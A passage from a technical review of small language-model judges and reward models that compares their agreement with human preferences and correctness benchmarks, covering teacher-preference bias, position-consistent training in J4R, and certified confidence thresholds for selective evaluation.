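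Training also improved direct scoring, but much of the benefit depended on having a reference answer, which most developers don't have for every user request. On FLASK, the 7B model's grades had a correlation of 0.545 with human grades, up from 0.377 for Mistral without this training, which closed 56% of the gap to GPT-4. Without reference answers, the correlation was 0.425, up from 0.331, which closed 33% of the gap.

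### Three earlier specialists

Prometheus 2 learned almost entirely from GPT-4. The developers of PandaLM, JudgeLM and Auto-J also relied on OpenAI's models, but to different degrees.

To train PandaLM, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare answers from small models fine-tuned on the same instructions. They prompted it to consider correctness first, but also conciseness, clarity, comprehensiveness and formality. PandaLM writes a verdict, a reason and its own reference answer.

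In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) took 105,000 requests, drew pairs of answers from eleven open models, and asked GPT-4 to score each answer and give its reasons. They fine-tuned Vicuna models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 of these examples. JudgeLM gives its scores before its reasons, so a user who doesn't need the reasons can stop it early.

Two of the training methods deal with known weaknesses. One shows the model pairs with the answers and their scores swapped, so that an answer's position carries no information. The other includes a reference answer in only some of the examples, because judges trained with references did badly without them, and vice versa.

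Zhu and colleagues report that JudgeLM reaches over 90% agreement, "surpassing" the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench. But the 90% is agreement with GPT-4, its teacher model, on requests like those JudgeLM was trained on, and the 82% comes from a different set of response pairs. The two figures therefore don't show whether JudgeLM matches human preferences as well as a person does.

Auto-J is the only one of the three whose training data started from human preference labels. Li and colleagues collected pairs that people had already labelled, from sources including Chatbot Arena, and asked GPT-4 to judge them using criteria written for each type of task. They kept only the verdicts that matched the human label, which left 3,436 pairs. They removed the criteria from the prompts before training, because models trained with them tended to paraphrase them.

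Auto-J was trained on far fewer comparisons than the others, yet it agreed with 55.0% of the labels in its test set when ties were included. That was about seven points below GPT-4 and 25 points above its base Llama 2 model. A drawback is that its training data exclude every pair on which GPT-4 and the human disagreed, so they contain no examples of GPT-4's judgment differing from people's.

### Results outside the training data

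In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested these three specialized judges and the first Prometheus on one another's test sets. They concluded that a fine-tuned judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4.

| Judge | JudgeLM test (GPT-4's labels) | PandaLM test (human labels) | Auto-J test (human labels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% |
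| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% |

GPT-4 did best on all three sets. The largest drops occurred when a judge had to do a task it had not been trained for. The first Prometheus, which had learned only to give grades, was right on 25% of JudgeLM's pairs when asked to pick a winner directly. Its score more than doubled when it graded each answer separately. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which had been trained to compare answers, gave grades that correlated at only about 0.4 with those in Prometheus's test set, compared with 0.86 for Prometheus and 0.74 for GPT-4.

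Judges trained on pairwise comparison transferred to other pairwise data better than the paper's conclusion might suggest. On PandaLM's own test set, Auto-J beat PandaLM, JudgeLM came within a point of it, and all three scored higher than GPT-3.5.

On LLMBar's natural items, the four specialists chose correctly 53% to 70% of the time, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4. On the four adversarial sets, where the wrong output looks better on the surface, the specialists scored between 17% and 47%, below chance, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the specialists choose by superficial quality. The specialists' training as judges may not be the cause, however. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which had no such training, also fell below chance on these items in tests by Bavaresco and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues did not test the specialists' base models.

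Fine-tuning also made the judges less responsive to instructions. When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before deciding, both kept giving the verdict first. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test set from 68% to 41%. It also lowered GPT-4's score there from 76% to 65%, so the problem was not limited to small specialist judges. Changing the prompt to ask about one quality, such as factual accuracy, barely affected Auto-J on three tests for made-up facts but raised its accuracy on a safety test from 72% to 87%.

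Huang and colleagues explain these results by arguing that a fine-tuned judge is a classifier for one task. They trained a 7B Vicuna model on each fine-tuned judge's training data, then did the same with DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of its size that can't write text. On JudgeLM's test set, Vicuna scored 82.4% and DeBERTa 81.3%. On PandaLM's, both scored about 72%. DeBERTa did much worse only on Auto-J's test set, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it. If a classifier can match a 7B language model on such a test, a high score on it is weak evidence that a judge understands the answers.

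Prometheus 2 was not part of that study, but *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) later reported results for it and many other small judges. On one benchmark of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer meets a stated requirement, Prometheus 2 7B was right 48.6% of the time, compared with 89.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained as a judge. Kim and colleagues had warned that a small model trained on one or two formats loses the ability to use others. In pairwise comparison, Prometheus 2 scored 72.0% on RewardBench, three points below Llama-3.1-8B, but beat it by about five points on Auto-J's test set.

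Chatbot Arena is a harder test for the early specialist judges. Salinas and colleagues found that, with ties kept, PandaLM-7B agreed with 38% of votes and JudgeLM-7B with 42%. Neither did better than the length rule, which scored 42%. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the Arena's requests, which are longer and more complex than those in the training data. Even on its own test set, PandaLM-7B scored only 62%, two points above the length rule.

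PandaLM and JudgeLM are based on models from early 2023, so these scores reflect both the training and the weakness of the base models. A cleaner test compares one model before and after training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on Auto-J's training pairs. Excluding ties, its agreement with people rose from 57.1% to 70.0% on MT-Bench and from 46.2% to 58.3% on Chatbot Arena. Training on 2,000 examples from the Preference Collection gave similar results, 73.4% and 58.5%.

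Training therefore carries over to Arena votes to some extent. But Mistral's original 46.2% was below chance, so part of the gain may come from learning to give a clear verdict in the right format. The trained model also scored 17 points below the untrained Qwen2.5-7B tested by Badshah and colleagues, which agreed with 75.1% of Arena votes. The two studies used different samples and prompts, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Someone choosing a small judge may gain more from a newer base model than from training an old one.

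### Bias towards the teacher's answers

A judge trained on GPT-4's evaluations may also learn to favour GPT-4's answers, which Liu and colleagues call teacher preference bias. Like other language models, GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers highly, and the smaller model learns this preference from the training data. The bias matters most when a developer uses such a judge to compare a new chatbot with GPT-4.

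To measure the bias, the researchers used MT-Bench pairs in which one answer came from GPT-4 and the other from a different model. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 62.8% of these pairs, and the Mistral judge trained on GPT-4's evaluations preferred it in 75.3%. The published comparison counts ties as losses for GPT-4, so any ties among the human labels would make the 62.8% too low. A second comparison, which avoids this problem, used the same model trained on the same pairs but with GPT-3.5's evaluations. This judge chose GPT-4's answer 66.5% of the time, almost nine points less often, although its overall agreement with people on MT-Bench was nearly the same.

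The second test used pairs of answers from the OffsetBias dataset. In each pair, GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer, such as one that was off topic or contained false facts, and another model had written a better one. Untrained Mistral chose the better answer 32.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% after training on GPT-3.5's evaluations and 18.2% after training on GPT-4's. All three rates are well below chance, so most of the problem is Mistral's existing preference for polished but wrong answers, which training on GPT-4's evaluations made stronger.

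The bias comes partly from the written feedback. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment using only pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, so that the two training sets differed only in their feedback. The judge trained on GPT-4's feedback was still five points less accurate on OffsetBias than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, compared with nine points before. In the examples they examined, GPT-4's feedback praised depth, vividness and citations, which are typical of its own answers, and the trained judge did the same while missing that an answer was off topic.

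Their remedy, AGDe-Judge, uses a cheaper assistant model to clean the training data before fine-tuning. The first step is to remove doubtful labels. The researchers take 1,000 pairs on which GPT-4 and the assistant agree and use them to train another small model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. They then calculate how strongly this model supports each of GPT-4's labels:

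m = log[π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)] − log[π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)]

Here y₁ is the answer GPT-4 preferred, y₂ is the other answer, and π₀ and π are the probabilities the model gives an answer before and after DPO. A high m means training on the agreed pairs made GPT-4's choice more likely relative to the alternative. Pairs with m below 5 are dropped. For the remaining pairs, the assistant lists any serious flaws in the two answers and rewrites GPT-4's feedback to account for them. The judge then trains on the revised data.

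With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on OffsetBias rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, and the judge chose GPT-4's answers on MT-Bench 68.7% of the time instead of 75.3%. Agreement with people rose slightly, to 71.5% on MT-Bench and 59.8% on the Arena. Using Qwen2.5-7B as the assistant worked about as well, so a developer could clean the data with an open 7B model. The method is sensitive to its threshold. Changing it from 5 to 0 or 10 lowered accuracy on OffsetBias to 28% or 24%, respectively. Even the best version did worse than guessing on that benchmark.

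### Newer specialists with eight billion parameters

Selene Mini, released by the company Atla in January 2025, addresses some of these criticisms. Atla trained it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets, covering pairwise comparison, direct scoring and yes-or-no questions. This variety was meant to prevent the narrowness that Huang and colleagues had found.

For each example, a language model wrote two critiques, one arguing for the correct verdict and one for a wrong verdict. The developers removed examples in which the first critique didn't support its verdict, and used a separate model to filter out poor data from the four largest datasets. They then trained Selene Mini with a form of DPO that raises the probability of the good evaluation, both in absolute terms and relative to the bad one. They left the critiques out of 30% of the training examples so that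 the judge could also give a verdict without a critique.

*Atla Selene Mini* reports an average score of 0.753 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 0.653 for the untrained Llama model, 0.735 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.768 for GPT-4o. The results on the six pairwise benchmarks are more mixed.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Selene Mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 75.0% | 89.1% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
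| EvalBiasBench (misleading answers) | 65.0% | 86.3% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 60.8% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 76.9% |
| Auto-J test set | 50.6% | 57.6% | 62.5% | 51.3% |
| HHH Alignment | 88.2% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 93.2% |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 73.0% | 68.8% | 73.1% | 76.5% |

Selene Mini gained most on the first two benchmarks, where one answer usually has a definite flaw, and it beat GPT-4o on both. On the other four, which rely on people's preferences between answers or summaries, training raised its average from 68.2% to 72.4%, still slightly below GPT-4o-mini's 73.8%. GPT-4o's low score on Auto-J's test set may be due to ties.

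In the same report, two other specialists based on Llama-3.1-8B, one from Salesforce and one from Skywork, dropped on LFQA like Selene Mini, from 73.0% to 68.9% and 64.2%. Their RewardBench scores rose from 75% to about 89%. All three teams' judges were therefore much better at finding flaws but worse at predicting which long answer people would prefer. RewardBench was a popular leaderboard at the time, which may have influenced what developers trained their judges to do.

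Selene Mini seems less rigid than the older specialists. Its lead over the untrained model on RewardBench held up across several prompt formats. Agreement with experts also rose, from 64% to 74% on medical conversations and from 66% to 72% on financial answers. These figures come from the company that made the judge. An early version ranked first among 26 models in Judge Arena, a public site where people vote on the judges' evaluations. However, voters may have rewarded persuasive critiques as well as correct verdicts.

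### Small reward models

A reward model is a specialist that writes nothing. It reads a request and one answer, and returns a number. Developers use reward models mainly to train chatbots, but they can also serve as judges, because the answer with the higher number wins. Typically, the difference between the two numbers gives the probability that people prefer answer A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

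If a reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.2, the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred is 0.69. Since the model reads each answer separately, their order can't affect the result. But the user gets no reasons for the scores and usually can't specify a new criterion.

Early small reward models agreed well with people only on some kinds of data. In tests by Kim and colleagues, UltraRM scored 83.7% on HHH Alignment but only 56.0% on MT-Bench, below Mistral-7B without training as a judge. PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters and compares two answers directly, scored 84.6% and 59.0% on the same benchmarks. HHH Alignment resembles PairRM's training data, which helps explain its high score there.

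More recent results on Arena votes also vary widely. *DualEval* (2026) compared a publicly available reward model with its developers' proprietary one on 891 pairs with a clear winner in the human vote.

| Type of request | Pairs | Public model | Proprietary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
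| General | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

Weighted by the number of pairs, the public model was right about 62% of the time and the proprietary model 75%. Badshah and colleagues also found 75% for a Qwen2.5-7B that had not been trained as a judge, on a different sample of Arena votes. The first comparison is between a public and a proprietary model, so it does not show how much size matters. But a developer who downloads a reward model can't assume it will predict people's votes better than a general chat model with a simple prompt.

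*S2J* (2025) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) both use a larger test, PPE Preference, which has 16,038 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena. With that many pairs, the standard error of a score is about 0.4 points, so small differences between reward models are measurable. A model's PPE Preference score is a better guide to its agreement with people than its RewardBench score.

Such a score is less independent if the model has already learned from Arena votes. *CSPF* (2026) combines signals from several existing reward models, adjusts the combination using Arena data, and treats PPE Preference as a test outside the training distribution. The pairs are new to the system, but the requests and voters come from the same website. Success on this test would show that the system can predict more Arena votes, but not that it can predict the preferences of other groups, such as a hospital's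 patients.

*RMGAP* (2026) raises a related objection, that most reward model benchmarks assume everyone prefers the same answer. It tests whether 24 reward models rank answers differently when the request calls for something different. A model that always scores the more detailed answer higher might do well on votes from users who like detail, but fail a user who asked for a single sentence.

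## Judging answers that must be checked for correctness

A 7B judge that predicts people's preferences fairly well can perform close to chance when it has to pick the correct one of two plausible answers. Badshah and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B matched 75% of Arena votes, excluding ties. On a 2025 benchmark of reasoning problems, the same model picked the correct answer about 51% of the time.

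### When both answers look right

An invented example shows the difficulty:

> Request: A coat costs £80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?
>
> Answer A: To find the original price, we need to reverse the discount. The discount was 20%, so we add 20% back to the sale price. 20% of £80 is £16, and £80 + £16 = £96. The coat originally cost £96.
>
> Answer B: £100, since £80 is 80% of it.

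Answer A is clear and its arithmetic is correct, but it calculates the 20% discount from the sale price instead of the original price. A judge can find the error by solving the problem (80 / 0.8 = 100) or by checking the result (20% off £96 leaves £76.80). A judge that can do neither must still give a verdict, and can only rely on length, tone and layout. Those cues often predict what people like in a chat, where fuller explanations tend to be welcome, but here they favour the wrong answer.

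In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue that a judge should first check whether each answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. They expect crowdworkers to misjudge correctness too when a problem is hard and time is short, so they use problems with known solutions instead of crowdworkers' votes.

They also found that models were about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The two scores differed more within individual subjects. All four models tested were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, but worse at judging code than at writing it.

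Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Variation in Verification* that models checking an answer tend to work out their own solution and compare the two. When a model rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39% of the time.

Giving the judge the right answer removes much of the difficulty. When Laddha and colleagues did this, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, at their better settings, judged solutions correctly 87% to 89% of the time. The best 14B model, Phi-4, reached 90%. A developer with an answer key can therefore use a small judge with little loss of accuracy. But Phi-4 ranked only ninth of sixteen at grading conversations, measured against the grades of two much larger models. Checking answers and rating conversations seem to draw on different abilities.

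### Three benchmarks with objective labels

To build JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. For each one, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote both, so they differ little in style. The main set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

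Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *J4R* to build ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs and adds questions on common sense, cause and effect, and multi-step inference. They paired the right and wrong answers closest in length, so that length would do little to reveal the right one. In one pair, taken from a competition problem, the task is to find the sum of all number bases that meet a condition. Both answers contain the same algebra, but one includes only the first valid base, 21, while the other also includes 49 and gives 70.

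The third benchmark is the correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), whose other half is Arena votes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had four models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, write 32 answers to each question. These sets are called best-of-K because developers often generate K answers and keep the one a judge rates highest. For judges that compare two answers at a time, the researchers drew five pairs per question, each with one right and one wrong answer. A baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably judges by length, averaged 46%, so judging by length, which beats guessing on Arena votes, does not seem to help here.

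### What guessing scores when both orders count

JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench credit a judge only when it is right in both orders of the two answers, as in Li and colleagues' test of Auto-J. If the judge can declare ties, one correct verdict and one tie also count. Frick and colleagues used a single random order, but Xu and colleagues rescored three of their PPE sets under the stricter rule.

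A judge that picks at random for each verdict would score ½ × ½ = 25%. One that always picks the first answer would score zero. A judge that follows an irrelevant rule unaffected by order, such as preferring the answer with more commas, would score about 50%. Tan and colleagues put random guessing at 50%, which is too high for most small judges because their guesses depend heavily on position.

A judge's ordinary accuracy, with each pair shown once in random order, equals its strict score plus half its flip rate. On ReasoningJudgeBench, Qwen2.5-7B had a strict score of 30.2% and flipped on 42.2% of pairs, which gives the 51% mentioned earlier. This assumes that every reply contains a verdict.

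Counting a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders affects comparisons with reward models, whose verdicts don't depend on order. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues found that Skywork's 8B reward model scored 62.3%, while its 8B judge, which writes out a verdict, scored 53.4%. But the judge was inconsistent on 18.9% of pairs, and its accuracy in a single order was 62.9%, so the reward model's apparent lead comes from the scoring rule.

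### Scores of small and large judges

The table shows strict scores from Xu and colleagues, with the PPE column averaging three sets on coding, mathematics and science.

| Judge | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | PPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, off the shelf | 38.9% | 30.2% | 38.6% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 24.9% | 18.9% | 30.1% |
| JudgeLRM-7B* | 33.7% | 11.9% | 31.4% |
| RM-R1-7B* | 16.3% | 15.1% | 34.0% |
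| RISE-Judge-7B | 44.6% | 34.7% | 46.4% |
| CompassJudger-7B | 49.1% | 37.8% | 44.0% |
| J4R-7B | 56.9% | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| RM-R1-14B | 46.9% | 43.7% | 47.8% |
| RISE-Judge-32B | 46.9% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| CompassJudger-32B | 54.6% | 46.5% | 50.7% |
| RM-R1-32B | 54.3% | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 50.3% | 45.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 74.9% | 58.5% | 71.9% |
| o1 (2024) | 83.7% | 73.1% | 72.9% |

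*These two judges often broke the required output format, which lowered their scores.

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, score far above the other judges. On JudgeBench, o1 leads Qwen2.5-7B by 45 points, whereas the widest gap between Mistral-7B and GPT-4 on human preferences was 24. Strict scoring exaggerates the difference because it penalises inconsistency as well as error. On ReasoningJudgeBench, o1's lead falls from 43 points to a still large 28 if each judge reads the pair only once.

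Prometheus 2 scored no better than two coin tosses on two of the three benchmarks. Tan and colleagues had measured its score on JudgeBench as 34.9%, using a criterion about factual validity, so the set-up can change a small judge's score by ten points. Training had still helped, since an early Mistral-7B prompted to give only a verdict chose the first answer 624 times out of 700 and scored 7%. PandaLM scored 13%, mostly because it called a tie on 479 of 700 readings. The researchers also had to cut long answers to fit its short input limit.

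Open models somewhat larger than the 7B class have since caught up with o1 on JudgeBench. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B averaged 84.0% across the benchmark's four subjects, compared with 77.5% for an older Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. These scores are only loosely comparable with o1's because the judges used a different prompt that focused on helpfulness.

### How J4R trains a 7B judge

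Prometheus 2 was trained to imitate GPT-4's written feedback, whereas Xu and colleagues trained J4R with reinforcement learning. J4R writes many evaluations of the same pair of answers, a program checks each verdict against the known solution, and training makes evaluations with correct verdicts more likely. The researchers started from CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge model, and needed only about 10,000 pairs, which they built from mathematics and reading-comprehension questions.

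The standard algorithm for this kind of training, GRPO, compares each evaluation with others of the same prompt. An evaluation with reward R gets the advantage

Â = (R − R̄) / σ

where R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the evaluation more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. J4R's reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, plus or minus half a point for format.

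The new version, EIS-GRPO, accounts for answer order. The judge writes 16 evaluations of the pair in each order. Each evaluation gets the sum of two advantages, one relative to all 32 evaluations and one relative to the 16 in the same order.

If a judge always picks the first answer, all 16 of its verdicts are right when the better answer comes first and all 16 are wrong when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders as unrelated prompts, and because the rewards within each order are identical, it gets no training signal from the pair. When the rewards are pooled across both orders, their mean and standard deviation are both one half (leaving out the format reward). Right verdicts then get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, which pushes the judge away from choosing by position.

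On JudgeBench, this raised the score from 49.1% to 56.9%. Ordinary GRPO reached 52.0%, or 51.7% when the researchers included both orders as separate examples and trained twice as long. Using only the comparison across all 32 evaluations gave no improvement. The older approach, imitating evaluations by Llama-3.1-70B, lowered the score to 42.9%.

Most of the gain came from consistency. J4R preferred the same answer in both orders on 81.1% of pairs, up from 68.9%. After the same conversion, its accuracy in a single order rose only from 64.7% to 66.3%, which could be chance with 350 pairs. On ReasoningJudgeBench it rose from 53.4% to 54.8%. J4R is therefore more consistent than CompassJudger-7B, but there is little evidence that it is much better at finding the mistake.

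J4R is the best judge of 14 billion parameters or fewer in the table, and its average over the three benchmarks, 50.4%, is close to CompassJudger-32B's 50.6% and RM-R1-32B's 51.8%. The comparison somewhat favors J4R, because CompassJudger-32B scored 59.1% on JudgeBench, above J4R, when it used its own prompt, which has it solve the problem first. But J4R writes much less than RM-R1-32B, about 270 tokens per verdict against 1,800. When Xu and colleagues let J4R use the same amount of computation, by taking a majority vote over 30 evaluations, it reached 64.9%.

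The paper's claim that J4R outperforms GPT-4o by 6.7% is doubtful. The figure uses an overall score of 47.2% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's scores on the three benchmarks average 48.8%. That reduces J4R's lead to 1.6 points, or about 3% in relative terms. J4R was clearly ahead only on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o is at a disadvantage because it judges its own answers. Even there, when Tan and colleagues used a prompt that told GPT-4o to solve the problem first, it scored 56.6%, almost the same as J4R.

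Training for correctness also lowered J4R's strict score on two tests of human preferences, from 83.3% to 77.8% on HHH Alignment and from 70.0% to 67.7% on LFQA. Its score on summaries rose by almost three points. A second version, trained from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, improved on all three tests. The drop therefore seems to affect judges that were already good at predicting preferences.

### Small models that reason before judging

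General-purpose models trained to reason may have made some specialist judges unnecessary. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, with one correct answer in each pair. It averages accuracy over both orders of the answers, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen3-8B, with no training as a judge, scored 65.6%, well above two specialist judges with 70 billion parameters (56.0% and 56.4%) and Claude-3.5-Sonnet (59.1%). Gemini-2.5-Pro scored much higher, at 82.1%. Further training as a judge did not necessarily help reasoning models. RM-R1-32B scored 62.6%, while Qwen3-32B, without that training, scored 72.4%.

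Qwen3-8B was less impressive on individual tasks. It scored 71% or 72% at choosing between programs or repairs, but only 54% at choosing between test cases, where it had to work out what a correct program would output.

Other studies also suggest that reasoning improves judging. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges that reasoned were more accurate than those that did not, and kept their verdicts more often when the researchers introduced biases (about 91% of the time, compared with 85%). In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3 judges generally agreed more closely with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, when they reasoned first. This is weaker evidence, because the larger model may be wrong.

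The benefit of reasoning is less certain when the judge is given the correct answer. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by nine points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by three. Salinas and colleagues found that explanations hurt judges' performance on Arena votes, where there is often nothing to work out. Reasoning probably helps most when the verdict depends on a calculation the judge can do.

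### Answers written by stronger models

Models from 2023 or earlier wrote the answers in MT-Bench and Auto-J's test set, and many of those in the early Arena data. A judge that could tell good answers from bad ones in 2023 may struggle with answers from 2026, whose mistakes are harder to see.

Zhou and colleagues had fifteen models check one another's answers, one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematical answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the difference is not simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones tended to make one early mistake and reason coherently from it.

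These figures probably overstate the problem for pairwise comparison. The checkers also accepted slightly more of the strong models' correct answers, so part of the change may come from a general tendency to accept polished work. That tendency would help both answers in a pair written by the same model.

But accuracy declines in pairwise tests too. Qwen3-8B picked the correct program 81% of the time when Claude-3.7-Sonnet had written both programs, 70% when Gemini-2.5-Flash had, and 60% when Gemini-2.5-Pro had. Harder problems may explain some of this decline. Jiang and colleagues could use only problems that the model writing the programs had solved in some attempts and failed in others, so the problems differed between the three sets. Tan and colleagues likewise found that pairs written by Claude-3.5-Sonnet were harder to judge than pairs written by GPT-4o. As a judge, GPT-4o scored 53.9%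 on Claude-3.5-Sonnet's pairs and 56.6% on its own.

A large judge's advantage over a small one does not always grow as the answers get stronger. When Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o to filter out wrong answers, GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the models writing the answers improved, because neither judge could catch many of the mistakes. The results on code are mixed. Gemini-2.5-Pro led Qwen3-8B by 9 points when judging Claude's programs. When judging Gemini's programs, it led by 13 points if the judges saw only the code and by 6 if they saw the whole reply.

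Judges also improve. Jiang and colleagues describe Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on JudgeBench as nearly perfect, although GPT-4o had scored only slightly above 50% on it the year before. A judge's accuracy seems to depend on how its ability compares with that of the model that wrote the answers, and a 7B model from 2024 falls further behind with each new generation of chatbots.

The older agreement figures are therefore probably too high for a 7B judge comparing 2026 models on mathematics, code or factual questions. They may be more accurate for requests that depend on taste, but these experiments can't confirm that because their labels record correctness rather than human votes.

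## Using a small judge only where it is confident

Qwen2.5-7B disagrees with about a quarter of decided Arena votes. If its confidence showed which verdicts were doubtful, a developer could discard those. Researchers call this selective evaluation. The judge gives a verdict when its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains.

Agreement is the share of accepted pairs on which the judge matches the human label, and coverage is the share of all pairs it accepts. A judge that accepts 600 of 1,000 pairs and matches the human label on 540 of them has 90% agreement and 60% coverage. Agreement is hard to interpret without coverage, because almost any judge can agree with people on a handful of obvious pairs.

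### How well confidence predicts agreement

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability a judge gives to the letter it chooses. Jung and colleagues found that this probability greatly overstates agreement with people. On AlpacaEval, the gap between Mistral-7B's confidence and its actual agreement averaged 37 percentage points. It agreed with people on 62% of pairs, so its average confidence must have been close to 99%. For GPT-4-turbo, the gap was 22 points.

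Even if a judge is consistently overconfident, its confidence can still be used to filter its verdicts, as long as it is higher when the judge is right. AUROC measures this as the probability that a random verdict matching the human label has higher confidence than a random one that doesn't, so a useful judge should score above 0.5. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.64, but Mistral-7B scored only 0.46, so a threshold on Mistral's raw probability would have removed good verdicts at least as readily as bad ones.

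Jung and colleagues propose an alternative called Simulated Annotators. They show the judge five pairs of answers with one person's choices, then have it predict that person's choice on a new pair. They repeat this for five people and use the average probability of the favoured answer as the judge's confidence. If the five probabilities for answer A are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, the confidence is 0.72. Chatbot Arena has only one label per pair, so the five prompts there use different example pairs instead.

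With this method, Mistral-7B's confidence gap on AlpacaEval fell from 37 points to 7.5, and its AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.63. On TL;DR, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. Measuring how much 20 written explanations differed in meaning took far more computation and did no better.

Much of the benefit remains even when the judge has no real people's choices to imitate. When Jung and colleagues replaced the human choices in GPT-4-turbo's prompts with random ones, its confidence gap on AlpacaEval still fell from 22 points to 11. Real choices reduced it to 9.5. Averaging over varied prompts may therefore be enough to reduce overconfidence. Real choices mattered more on TL;DR, where the gap was 8 points with random choices and 4 with real ones.

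### Certifying a threshold

A developer sets the confidence threshold with a calibration set, a sample of pairs that people have already labelled. Taking the lowest threshold at which the judge agrees with, say, 90% of the labels is unreliable, because this rule favours thresholds that happened to do well on that sample. On new pairs, thresholds chosen this way usually met their target in only about half of Jung and colleagues' trials.

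Jung and colleagues therefore require a safety margin. Suppose the judge accepts n calibration pairs at some threshold and disagrees with people on k of them. The upper bound on its true disagreement rate is the highest rate that could still plausibly produce so few disagreements:

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here δ is the accepted risk that an unlucky calibration set leads to a bad threshold. Jung and colleagues set it to 0.1. A threshold passes if R⁺ is no higher than α, the highest disagreement rate the developer will tolerate.

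With no disagreements, the probability in the formula is (1 − R)ⁿ. To certify 90% agreement, 0.9ⁿ must be no more than 0.1. It is 0.109 at n = 21 and 0.098 at n = 22, so 22 accepted pairs are enough. One disagreement raises the requirement to 38 pairs, and two raise it to 52. With 100 accepted pairs, at most five can be disagreements, so the judge must reach 95% agreement on the calibration set to certify 90%.

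The procedure tests thresholds in an order fixed in advance. It starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, loosens it step by step, and stops at the first failure. Testing a hundred thresholds and keeping any that passed would make it more likely that a bad one passed by chance. With the fixed order, the procedure can end on a threshold whose true disagreement is too high only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold in the sequence, and the probability of that is at most δ.

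For at least 90% of possible calibration sets, the judge will agree with people on at least the target share of the pairs it accepts. This guarantee holds for both weak and strong judges, but a weak judge will accept fewer pairs.

### Passing doubtful pairs to a larger judge

Pairs that a small judge skips can go to a better judge. Jung and colleagues built a cascade in which Mistral-7B evaluates every pair, GPT-3.5-turbo evaluates those that Mistral-7B skips, and GPT-4-turbo evaluates those that both skip. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the pair gets no verdict.

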